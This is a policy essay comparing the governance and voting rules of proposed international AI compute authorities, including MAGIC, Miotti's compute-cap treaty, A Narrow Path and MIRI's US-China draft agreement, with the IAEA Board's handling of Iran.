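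The next finding of non-compliance, in June 2025, concerned Iran's failure to credibly explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the following day, and the United States later joined the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and has since refused inspectors access to the bombed sites. The resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026 did not change this. American aircraft were again striking Iran on the day the second one passed.

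Fifteen months after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against. In a joint statement, China, Russia and Iran said the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The Council met on 27 October, and the director-general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by mid-November the only inspections of the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for.

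The Board sent similar reports on Iran in 2006 and 2026, with very different results. The IAEA's voting rule was the same, but two states with vetoes in the UN Security Council had changed their positions. War also makes the later case a poor test of safeguards in normal conditions. Iran says the strikes have made safe access to the damaged sites materially impossible, while Grossi sees no technical obstacle.

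The outcome of a vote can also depend on whether the majority is measured against the votes cast or the whole Board. All six resolutions won more than two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of the whole Board, but only the February 2006 resolution won two thirds of the whole Board, which is 24 votes. With that threshold, the September 2026 referral would have failed by one vote, even though only three states opposed it. The Board would have adopted none of the six resolutions if it had required consensus.

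Unpaid dues could affect the outcome of such a close vote. In both 2026 ballots, one member could not vote because it was in arrears. A compute authority with a similar rule would want to decide whether a member in arrears still counts towards the total used to calculate the majority.

### What the Board cannot decide

The IAEA Board can approve projects for which members ask the agency's help, and it can attach safeguards to them. Outside those projects, the agency inspects where a state has agreed to inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency, but it does not put the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states under the Board's authority. The Board does not run national nuclear programmes, and no state needs its permission to build a reactor or enrich uranium.

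Routine IAEA inspections check the material that a state has declared. If the agency finds signs of something undeclared, it can request further checks, including a special inspection, but it cannot force entry. The Statute also allows the agency to own plants and store nuclear material, though it has made little use of this power apart from a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The agency's headquarters in Vienna depend on an agreement with Austria.

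A board with the same powers over compute could establish that a developer's reports were false, or that a state had refused entry to a data centre, but it could not stop a training run. Several of the proposed compute authorities would license training in advance, a power the IAEA Board has never had over national programmes. Letting 18 other states decide whether its companies may train their next model is a bigger concession for a government than risking being outvoted on a report to the Security Council, so the IAEA's experience with majority voting is only weak evidence that states would accept the same rule for licences.

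## What did the ControlAI plan and its forerunners propose?

Some designs for a compute authority would give it a power over AI training that the IAEA lacks over national nuclear programmes. One is *A Narrow Path*, the plan that Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors wrote for the campaign group ControlAI in 2024. It followed three related proposals that Miotti, ControlAI's founder, worked on in the autumn of 2023, and a separate treaty that Bilge drafted. Miotti's three proposals describe in some detail what the new body could forbid but, like the American papers of 1946, leave out who would run it.

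### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Member states would ban everyone but the consortium from training AI above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to prevent larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also withhold AI chips, and the designs and equipment for making them, from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

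The United States and China might champion the project with a first group of supporters, but that group would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Countries with no leading AI company would share in the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues add that such countries could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but they do not explain how, and their design gives small states no board seat, no vote and no say in choosing a director.

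Joining would not give a government access to the research either. Hausenloy and colleagues expect inclusion to conflict with security, so they propose broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced work. The consortium would select individual researchers for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and aim for international representation where possible. It would also vet its findings before sharing them with outside researchers, including those from member states. A member could therefore give up advanced AI of its own without seeing what the consortium builds, whereas the two African states that joined the IAEA Board without a vote in 1961 could at least attend its meetings.

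In some versions of the plan, outsiders could use some of the consortium's computing power remotely through a "compute bank", and safety research outside the consortium would concentrate on problems such as understanding how models work internally. The plan does not assign anyone the job of choosing between applicants.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), written for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, proposed more powers for the same consortium. MAGIC would set the threshold, revise it as algorithms improve and certify the national regulators that supervise smaller but still risky runs. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of arrangements to detect an emergency, raise the alarm and halt a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would hold drills every few months, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

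The paper does not identify who inside MAGIC would choose the threshold. It could be a director, a panel of scientists or an assembly of all the members, and there is little reason to expect the three to choose the same figure.

The paper is a little more specific about when the consortium may build more powerful systems. It may do so once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" have compelling evidence that they can proceed safely. If both groups must be convinced, each has a veto. If "world leaders" means the head of every member government, any one of them could prolong the halt indefinitely. If it means only the major AI powers (Miotti's examples are the United States, the United Kingdom and China), most members would have no part in the consortium's most important decision. Either reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise of democratic oversight.

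States would also have less choice about joining than in 1946, when the Americans answered the Soviet objection to majority rule by pointing out that no state had to sign. Miotti would deny advanced hardware to states that stay out, and use sanctions to encourage them to join and diplomatic measures to stop them from developing smarter-than-human AI. A government that signs under this pressure has hardly consented to being outvoted, so it has a better claim to a fair voting rule than the Soviet Union had.

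Whoever drafted the treaty would fill the gaps. *Taking control* sets out a timetable in which one country caps training at home and then drafts the agreement. Governments would see the text at a second summit six months after the British one, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. That deadline passed in November 2024 without a treaty.

### A treaty with a conference and no board

Miotti (2023) drafted the cap as a fourteen-article treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would prohibit the development and use of systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. They would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of compute.

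The closest thing to a governing body is a conference of all the parties, which would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. The draft does not specify a quorum, the majority needed to change the threshold, or whether each state has one vote. On the most cautious reading, a new threshold would bind only the states that agreed to it, which amounts to consensus.

Article VI adds a second body by obliging the parties to negotiate in good faith on an agency that would verify compliance, conduct research on powerful AI and adjust both thresholds. Presumably the conference would then discuss changes and the agency would make them. The agency could even lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely, although the parties have yet to negotiate its board, staff and voting rule.

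If those negotiations stalled and the conference deadlocked, the cap would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft's summary expects the thresholds to come down as algorithms improve, but nothing lowers them automatically.

The gap may come from the treaties Miotti used as models: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's treaty. States could negotiate the non-proliferation treaty without designing a new board because the IAEA already existed, and AI has no equivalent. The Chemical Weapons Convention did create an organisation with a governing board and voting rules, but the compute-cap draft does not copy that part.

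The draft would enter into force sixty days after any two states had ratified it. In 1946, by contrast, the UN Atomic Energy Commission recommended that its system start only once the states necessary to its success had ratified. A low threshold brings a treaty into force quickly, but it lets a very small group set the precedents. With two members, a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and consensus all require both votes, so the founders would have little reason to settle the voting rule before a third state joined. By then they might already have negotiated the agency.

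An outvoted state could withdraw on six months' notice. It would have to explain which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would judge for itself whether any had. The right to withdraw protects a minority without giving it a veto. It also means the cap lasts only as long as the leading AI powers want it to, since any of them could be free of it six months after losing a vote.

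The draft relies on the UN Security Council to handle suspected breaches. States would report anyone suspected of developing highly dangerous AI directly to the Council, without a vote like the one the IAEA Board takes before it reports a country. A permanent member could still veto action against itself. Inspection is less settled, since the parties would only promise to negotiate a protocol allowing independent evaluators into their territory.

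The three texts compare as follows.

| | MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | *Taking control* (Miotti) | Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; yearly conference of all parties |
| Membership | Open to all states | States that sign, with pressure on others to join | Any state that ratifies |
| Voting rule | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
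| Head | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Location | A neutral country, such as Singapore | Not specified | Geneva for the conference; not specified for the agency |
| Who changes the compute limit | MAGIC | MAGIC, with yearly discussion among signatories | Conference reviews it; future agency adjusts it |
| Who may train above the limit | MAGIC | MAGIC | Nobody, though the future agency would research powerful AI |

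In the earlier example, ten states voted on whether a developer could train a system with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the compute-cap treaty, that run falls between the two thresholds, so the developer would deal with its own government and the ten states would not vote. The same is true under *Taking control*, except that MAGIC would have certified the regulator. Bilge's treaty reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory, so the developer could not do the run itself even if its government approved.

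A tenfold difference in the threshold is therefore enough to move this decision from a national government to an international laboratory. In all of these designs, the rule for changing the threshold matters more than any rule for approving individual runs, but none of the three texts in the table includes such a rule.

### A commission and a separate laboratory

*A Narrow Path* gives the International AI Safety Commission and the research unit GUARD separate parts of the work that MAGIC would have combined. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1 adds the international bodies, and in Phase 2 researchers develop the science needed for powerful AI that stays under human control.

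According to the executive summary, the Phase 1 institutions are meant to keep the controls from collapsing because of geopolitical rivalry or because a state or private group breaks away. The summary doesn't cover seats, votes, leadership or funding, so any detail on these would be in the full plan.

Miotti discussed the plan in an October 2024 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He wanted an oversight system that would benefit all its participants and keep the major AI powers together rather than in an arms race. He said the twenty-year figure was mainly meant to force precision, because planners can check whether the proposed measures would last that long. He also thought governments need about that much time to build new institutions.

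Twenty years is also a long time for a voting rule to remain suitable. The IAEA's members approved a larger Board in 1999 but have still not brought the change into force. The countries and companies that lead in AI could change several times over a similar period, and a commission whose seats reflected the year it was founded would then be badly out of date.

The interviewer raised the objection that institutions able to stop everyone on earth from building superintelligence would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and that most people are glad of it. This is a fair defence of having a prohibition, but it is less reassuring about who would administer one, because the nuclear rules let a few recognised states keep arsenals that others have promised not to acquire. A government worried about similarly unequal treatment under an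 AI agreement would want to know how seats and votes were allocated before it signed.

One suggestion from readers who commented on the summary of *A Narrow Path* was that GUARD should raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions, which might make the industry more willing to accept it. This would help with funding, but shareholders normally expect votes, and a laboratory with paying customers has a reason to want permissive safety rules.

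The commenter also wanted the regulator to hold the kill switch, because a developer or cloud company that loses money by shutting a model down may hesitate. The company could sue for damages if the regulator used the switch needlessly. This arrangement suits decisions that cannot wait for a board to meet, since disputes are settled after the shutdown.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would divide the work further. It suggests a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory for research and a separate mechanism for settling disputes. States would allow very high-risk AI only inside the laboratory and would prohibit anything that posed an extreme risk to humanity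 until sufficient safety measures existed.

One advantage of this structure is that the bodies can use different voting rules. The council could vote by qualified majority, while the scientific commission could publish its disagreements without voting on them. The public would then know if the council overruled its scientists. In MAGIC, the same institution does the science and sets the limit, so such a disagreement could stay private.

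PauseAI, another campaign group, has also proposed an international agreement, which Scholefield and colleagues list alongside Bilge's treaty. In Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti continues to argue for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. A ban would need fewer routine votes than a licensing system, but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular AI system fell under it, and those judgements would probably be the contentious ones.

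### Why the laboratory should not set its own limits

Miotti's earlier work makes a good argument for separating the two functions. *Taking control* attacks "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to test their models and add safeguards as the models become more capable. Miotti objects that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, that nobody outside can enforce the promise, and that a company may abandon it if a competitor looks more dangerous.

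MAGIC would have no competitor while the ban held, so it would not face pressure to race. The rest of the objection applies to it quite well. The consortium would produce the evidence that its own systems were safe and then help decide whether that evidence was good enough. Its researchers might have spent years on a system by then and would presumably want to see it run.

The monopoly adds a conflict of interest that no company has. Each time the consortium lowered the threshold, it would take work from outside developers for itself. It would tend to gain money and prestige from being strict with others and lenient with its own projects. I doubt most of its staff would think this way, but a treaty should not depend on that.

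Bilge's treaty handles this more simply, with a ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that also binds the joint laboratory, so no second body is needed to assess the laboratory's evidence. But the ceiling goes out of date as algorithms improve, which again raises the question of who may revise it.

Keeping rule-making and research in one body also has advantages. The people who study the most powerful models are likely to be the first to notice that a threshold has become too loose, and a single body can act on their warning without having to persuade another organization.

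Secrecy is the harder problem. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC's sensitive systems off the internet, divide its scientists into compartments and threaten them with prison for disclosing secrets. A separate commission would need enough access to check the laboratory's claims, but each additional inspector could leak information. If government delegates sit on the commission's board, rival powers must either be shown the world's most sensitive AI research or vote without seeing the evidence.

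One compromise would follow the model of the IAEA, whose Board acts on its inspectors' findings. A commission could employ a small technical staff with full access to the laboratory, who would give the board their conclusions but withhold the details. Because the board would have little means of checking them, the staff would become very influential, and states would probably fight over who appointed their chief.

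Separation seems worth this trouble when the laboratory wants to move to a more powerful system. Such decisions should be rare, and a delay of a few months does little harm if nobody else is allowed to move ahead. In an emergency, however, it makes more sense to let either body order a halt alone and to require both to agree before work resumes.

### When the same states control both

Two bodies are a weak check on each other if the same governments run them. Suppose the ten states from the earlier example all sit on the commission, and four of them pay for the joint laboratory and supply most of its researchers. The laboratory wants to train a much larger model, which those four support and the other six oppose.

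If the commission must approve the run by a majority of all its members, the motion needs six votes and fails with only the four funders in favor. If the laboratory may instead go ahead unless the commission forbids it, the six opponents can stop the run by a majority of all members, but not if the treaty requires two thirds, which is seven votes. A high threshold therefore makes it harder for the commission to stop a run when the laboratory may proceed by default.

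The treaty could bar the four from voting on their own laboratory's runs. They might then refuse to pay for it or to join.

The problem gets worse when fewer states are in charge. If the United States and China led both bodies, no third country could do much about a run that they both wanted. Scher and colleagues also give these two states the leading role in their draft. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as a way to encourage new ideas. Such a network might also reduce this problem, because different states could lead different laboratories, though it would be somewhat less secure.

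The rules on seats could also concentrate control gradually. A commission might copy the IAEA and reserve seats for the most technically advanced states. Once only the joint laboratory could build advanced models, a country's standing in AI research would depend heavily on how many of its scientists worked there. The laboratory's hiring would therefore influence which countries sat on the body that supervised it.

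The same states might control the results. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to share the benefits equitably, first from scientific discoveries and later from AI that could automate a large part of the economy. But the consortium would release a discovery only after verifying that it posed no safety risk. Whoever makes that judgement could keep a valuable result from other members by calling it dangerous, and those members would find it hard to challenge the decision without seeing the result. Members outside the laboratory would need a right to have such refusals reviewed by people whom the laboratory's main funders did not appoint.

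## What follows if the United States and China each hold a veto?

In the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, the United States and China run every organ, and either could block nearly all the coalition's collective decisions.

### A council of two

Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council and a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body, but no assembly in which the coalition's member states can vote.

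The Council's initial members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the director-general and approves challenge inspections. Every "proactive" decision needs consensus, so a proposal fails if the two disagree. The draft doesn't define "proactive", which presumably means anything that would change the status quo. Each Council member can also veto decisions of the Technical Body, including those made under powers the Council has delegated to it. The Council may invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they do not vote.

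The director-general serves for four years and can be reappointed once. Appointment and recall appear to need consensus, so neither country could dismiss a director-general alone, which gives the office some independence. Both countries must also agree to a second term, so a first-term director-general has a reason not to anger either. The draft doesn't provide for an acting head if the two countries cannot agree on a successor.

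The Technical Body tracks chips, tests models, keeps a list of permitted training techniques and proposes changes to technical definitions. Only Council members pay for its regular budget, on a scale they set together.

MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, leaves these rules unchanged. It describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries, which allows for enlargement without committing to it.

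### Two signatures for a training run

Article IV prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not restrict those below 10²² FLOP. For runs in between, the developer's government must give the Technical Body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing before it starts.

Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list, but the draft does not limit refusals to code that fails this check. It also sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal against a refusal.

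The run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in the earlier example falls in this band, and under this draft the ten states' vote count does not matter. If the United States supported the run and China abstained, it could not start, because an inspector who does not sign has the same effect as one who refuses.

Article IV names the United States and China instead of referring to members of the Council. A third state that joined the Council would therefore get a veto over the Technical Body but would have no inspector who could withhold a signature. Anyone enlarging the Council would have to decide whether to amend Article IV too.

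The rule also puts a rival's officials inside commercial laboratories. Inspectors may not carry away data or storage devices, but the Technical Body passes everything it receives to both governments. China could veto an American training run to slow a competitor, and the United States could retaliate. If both vetoed everything, all new training above 10²² FLOP would stop without anyone breaking the agreement. People who mainly fear superintelligence could accept that outcome, but a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic model would find it harder to accept. The director-general can authorise exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and similar uses, but either country can veto them.

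### The earlier draft had fifteen seats

An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed a very different board. It accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a plenary, a governing board and a secretariat, modelled on the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

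| | Book draft (September 2025) | Draft agreement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All members, one vote each, meeting at least yearly | None, but a review conference every three years |
| Governing board | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary board decisions | Majority | Consensus |
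| Appointing or recalling the director-general | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change after thirty days | Majority of those present and voting | Council approval, with a veto for each member |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days | Written approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Exception for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two thirds of the board | Technical Body authorises, unless a Council member vetoes |
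| Amending the treaty | Acceptance by every member | Consensus of the Council |
| Regular budget | All members pay | Council members pay |

The five permanent members would have had guaranteed seats on this board but no vetoes, so the other states could have outvoted the United States and China together. After an emergency change, the board would have had 24 hours to look for consensus before voting. If only the minimum of ten states attended, six votes would always have been enough.

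The default outcome for a training run when the agency did not respond also changed, from approval in September to refusal in November. Under the September rule, however, the agency could extend its review repeatedly, and a government could appeal against excessive delay. The agency in the book draft would also have kept the details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would have informed every member.

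A central agency needs governments' trust, but they may suspect that its most powerful members control it. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers, in the annotations to its draft, a smaller body that starts with only the United States and China. The two could verify each other's compliance while giving up as little autonomy as possible, and bring in other states later. The fifteen-seat board was meant for a world in which many governments had already recognised the danger.

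### The comparison with the nuclear Board

The November draft says the Executive Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has no such board, so the phrase must refer to the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is older than the treaty.

The draft's council only slightly resembles the IAEA Board. Both appoint a director-general for four years and supervise the staff, but the Board's 35 members decide by majority or two-thirds vote, without vetoes. In June 2025, the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance even though China voted against it, which would have been a veto under the draft's rules.

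The claim fits the book draft much better. That version had elected regional seats and one vote per member, and it took its voting procedures from the IAEA, though it gave the guaranteed seats to the permanent members of the Security Council rather than to the most technically advanced states. The comparison seems to be left over from that draft, as is a reference to an International Superintelligence Agency in the notes on another article.

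The drafters also cite closer precedents, the American–Soviet treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms. Under those treaties each side checked the other's compliance, and no third country had a vote. The treaties are evidence that two rivals can accept intrusive verification of each other, but much weaker evidence that other countries will accept limits that those rivals administer.

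### What happens when the two disagree

A veto favours the default outcome, which in this draft differs from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Result if one Council member refuses | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or abolish the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | The limit stays | Protects it |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start | Protects it |
| Allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP as an exception | No exception | Protects it |
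| Transfer chipmaking equipment between members | No transfer | Protects it |
| Keep an emergency tightening beyond thirty days | The old limit returns | Weakens it |
| Pause a run that has already started | The run continues | Weakens it |
| Cap yearly production of AI chips | No cap | Weakens it |
| Find that a member has broken the agreement | No finding | Weakens it |
| Appoint a director-general | The post may stay empty | Weakens it |
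| Adopt a budget | No new budget | Weakens it |

The veto protects the halt when someone needs permission, and weakens it when the coalition itself has to act.

Lifting the halt requires approval, and neither the United States nor China can vote it through over the other's objection. The agreement has no expiry date, so it stays in force if the Council deadlocks. The proposal suggests conditions for negotiators to consider, such as a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) over several years, but the articles themselves contain no such test.

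The two vetoes protect the halt only while the United States and China disagree. As MIRI explains, amendments need only the Council's consensus, so the two countries could agree to end the halt even if every other member objected. The book draft made repeal harder. An amendment required every member to accept it, or to stay silent for ninety days if the board had recommended it, so a single small state could have kept the prohibition in place. But the book draft also made the prohibition easier to weaken, because a simple majority of the board could have approved a higher FLOP limit without an amendment.

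A country that cannot lift the halt by vote can still leave with twelve months' notice. It would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first, and other members could use force against it if it later pursued superintelligence. These are heavy penalties for a small state, but it is less clear who would impose them on the United States or China. The veto therefore protects the halt only while both prefer to remain members.

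Stopping an approved training run is harder than refusing one at the start. Suppose both inspectors approve an American run, and three weeks later the Technical Body finds worrying capabilities and orders a pause. Each Council member has a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses, so on a literal reading the United States could cancel the order. China's inspector has no stated right to withdraw the approval. If approvals were revocable, the inspector could stop the run by withdrawing it.

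The same problem arises when one of the two is accused of a breach. The accused country can block a formal finding, but that does not necessarily settle the dispute. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" without a prior vote if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. As a last resort, these can include cyberattacks and military strikes. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the attacker sits on the Council, it can presumably veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. Deadlock in the Council could therefore push an accuser towards Protective Actions.

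### Tightening a limit in thirty days

If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size below which chip clusters are exempt from monitoring, or the boundaries of the research ban. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval.

The drafters chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is the slow end of Barnett's range. At that rate, after *t* years a run at the same limit would achieve what would have taken 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, the Council would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP.

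| Years without a change | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth in starting-year FLOP | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After one year of deadlock, the limit would allow the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters place near the state of the art in August 2025. On the same trend, a treaty signed in December 2026 would need a lower starting limit, about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, to be as strict as 10²⁴ was in August 2025. The research ban is supposed to slow this trend, so the table shows what happens if the ban fails.

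Steady progress at this rate adds only about 9% in thirty days, which hardly calls for emergency powers. Those powers matter more after a sudden advance. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If researchers found something comparable, the director-general could lower the limit to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. A month later, one government's refusal would restore the old limit, and developers could build systems that had previously needed about seven times as much computation.

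The Council may be able to cancel emergency changes before the thirty days end. In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI describes these changes as effective for thirty days "unless the Council objects". The draft's text allows this reading, because the veto over the Technical Body has no waiting period.

Article XIV lets the Technical Body change technical definitions subject to a veto, so a routine reduction would apparently remain in force until somebody objected, whereas an emergency reduction ends unless the Council acts. A director-general who expected both governments to be inattentive would therefore do better to use the ordinary procedure. Article III, however, describes the Technical Body's role as proposing changes, so negotiators would need to settle which article prevails.

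The rule on inspectors makes the lapse less serious. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs the signatures of both countries' inspectors, so either country can tighten the rules in this band alone. A government that wanted a limit of 10²³ FLOP could tell its inspector to refuse anything larger for as long as it liked.

The draft is weakest below 10²² FLOP, where no run needs approval. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, can do that much training in about a week. If the threefold trend holds, after a little over four years such a run would achieve what took 10²⁴ FLOP, the original limit, at the start. Anyone with about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices could then do this unobserved. To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower the monitoring threshold or the permitted cluster size, and either change would need the consent of both governments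 to last longer than thirty days.

One remedy would be to keep an emergency tightening in force until both countries agreed to reverse it. But a single government, with a sympathetic director-general, could then impose ever stricter limits on the other. The drafters also worry about overzealous officials whose restrictions inconvenience the public for little benefit. A narrower rule might let the director-general lower the thresholds only as fast as measured algorithmic progress, and require consensus for anything stricter. This would maintain the level of capability the coalition originally agreed on, and neither government could use this power to renegotiate it.

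### What another veto would cost

If each Council member agrees to a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others, consensus among *n* members has probability 0.8ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows. With majority voting, a larger council makes agreement more likely, because a few refusals can't block the proposal.

| Council members | Consensus | Two-thirds majority | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
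| 2 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| 15 | 4% | 94% | 99.6% |

For fifteen members to reach consensus as often as two do, each would have to agree 97% of the time.

Repeated failure matters most for the thresholds. If the Council votes once a year on lowering them, a council of two has a 13% chance of failing twice in a row. The chance rises to 45% with five members and 93% with fifteen. Two failures would let the limit loosen ninefold if the drafters' trend holds.

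Governments do not decide independently. With two members, this makes little difference, because if each agrees 80% of the time, both will agree between 60% and 80% of the time. With fifteen members, all could agree anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time. A council of close allies would reach consensus far more often than the table suggests, but it would not include both the United States and China.

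By the same arithmetic, extra vetoes make the council less likely to lift the halt too early. If each member independently had a 0.5 probability of wrongly agreeing to lift it, a council of two would make the mistake 25% of the time and a council of five only 3%. Extra vetoes therefore make the halt harder to maintain but also harder to end.

### The case for two, and the case against

The draft argues for a small Council mainly on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, and that both will insist on verifying compliance for themselves. It therefore builds on their existing intelligence services and centralises only what it must, such as defining the limits. The Technical Body can still act quickly, and requiring both countries' consent makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure.

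The drafters also say they have not settled who belongs on the Council. They leave the seats to negotiation because other permanent members of the Security Council, and countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if it suits their interests. This is realistic about how treaties are made, but it gives the two founders a strong position. The draft has no procedure for admitting a new Council member, and changing the governance structure takes an amendment, which needs consensus. Each founder could therefore keep out the other's allies, and the easiest compromise would often be to admit nobody.

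Amendments would bind the other members, who would have no vote on them. These members can recommend changes, which the Council need not adopt, and attend the review conference, which has no stated power to decide anything. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players because they control crucial links in the chip supply chain, yet neither has a seat initially.

Disputes unrelated to AI could also disrupt a council of two. During a tariff dispute, either government could hold up the budget or the choice of a director-general to gain leverage, and there would be no third voting member to broker a deal.

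A council can add members without adding vetoes. For example, a council of fifteen could decide by a majority of eight that must include the United States and China. If each member again agrees with probability 0.8, a proposal passes 64% of the time, almost exactly as often as in a council of two. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, but they would need six of the other thirteen members to vote with them. Any eight of those thirteen could therefore stop the two countries from ending the halt early.

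## What changes if votes are weighted by money, compute or population?

MIRI's Council of two favours the United States and China by naming them. A treaty can also favour large states by allocating votes in proportion to money, compute or population. The United States would have about 72% of the votes if they were weighted by one measure of compute, 26% if by economic output and 4% if by population. However, a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often its vote changes the result.

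### Voting share and voting power

A member's share of the votes can differ from its voting power, which is its ability to change the outcome. Suppose a body needs 51 of 100 votes to pass a motion, and its three members hold 50, 49 and 1. The largest member can pass a motion with either of the others, but those two cannot pass one without it. The member with 49 votes therefore has no more voting power than the member with one.

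The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures a member's voting power by how often its vote is decisive. A member's vote is decisive in a coalition that has enough votes to pass a motion but would fall short without that member. The member's index is the number of coalitions in which its vote is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

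In the example, three coalitions can win: the largest member with the 49-vote member, the largest with the one-vote member, and all three together. The largest member is decisive in all three coalitions, and each of the others is decisive only when it is the largest member's sole partner. That makes five decisive positions, so the indices are 60%, 20% and 20%.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although Britain votes with the United States far more often than Russia does. It accounts for the voting rules but not for alliances, threats or the choice of what to put to a vote.

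### Votes for money

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes weighting votes by investment. Members would build AGI jointly rather than pause its development. The project would contract the work to one or more AI companies, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

The body Forethought proposes would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with one another. The chip industry depends on the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan could join later, but Forethought hopes that leaving it out of the founding group would make it easier for China to take part. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population, and Forethought concedes that such a group is unjust to everyone else.

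Each member has votes in proportion to its equity, which gives the United States 52%. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its Banzhaf index on those decisions is 100%, and every other member's is zero, regardless of its equity. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its parameters, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

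Suppose first that the other eight founders hold 6% of the votes each. The United States and any three of them then have 70%, which is more than the two thirds needed for a major decision. But the rule also requires six founders to agree, so the United States needs five partners. The other eight have 48% between them and cannot pass anything without the United States.

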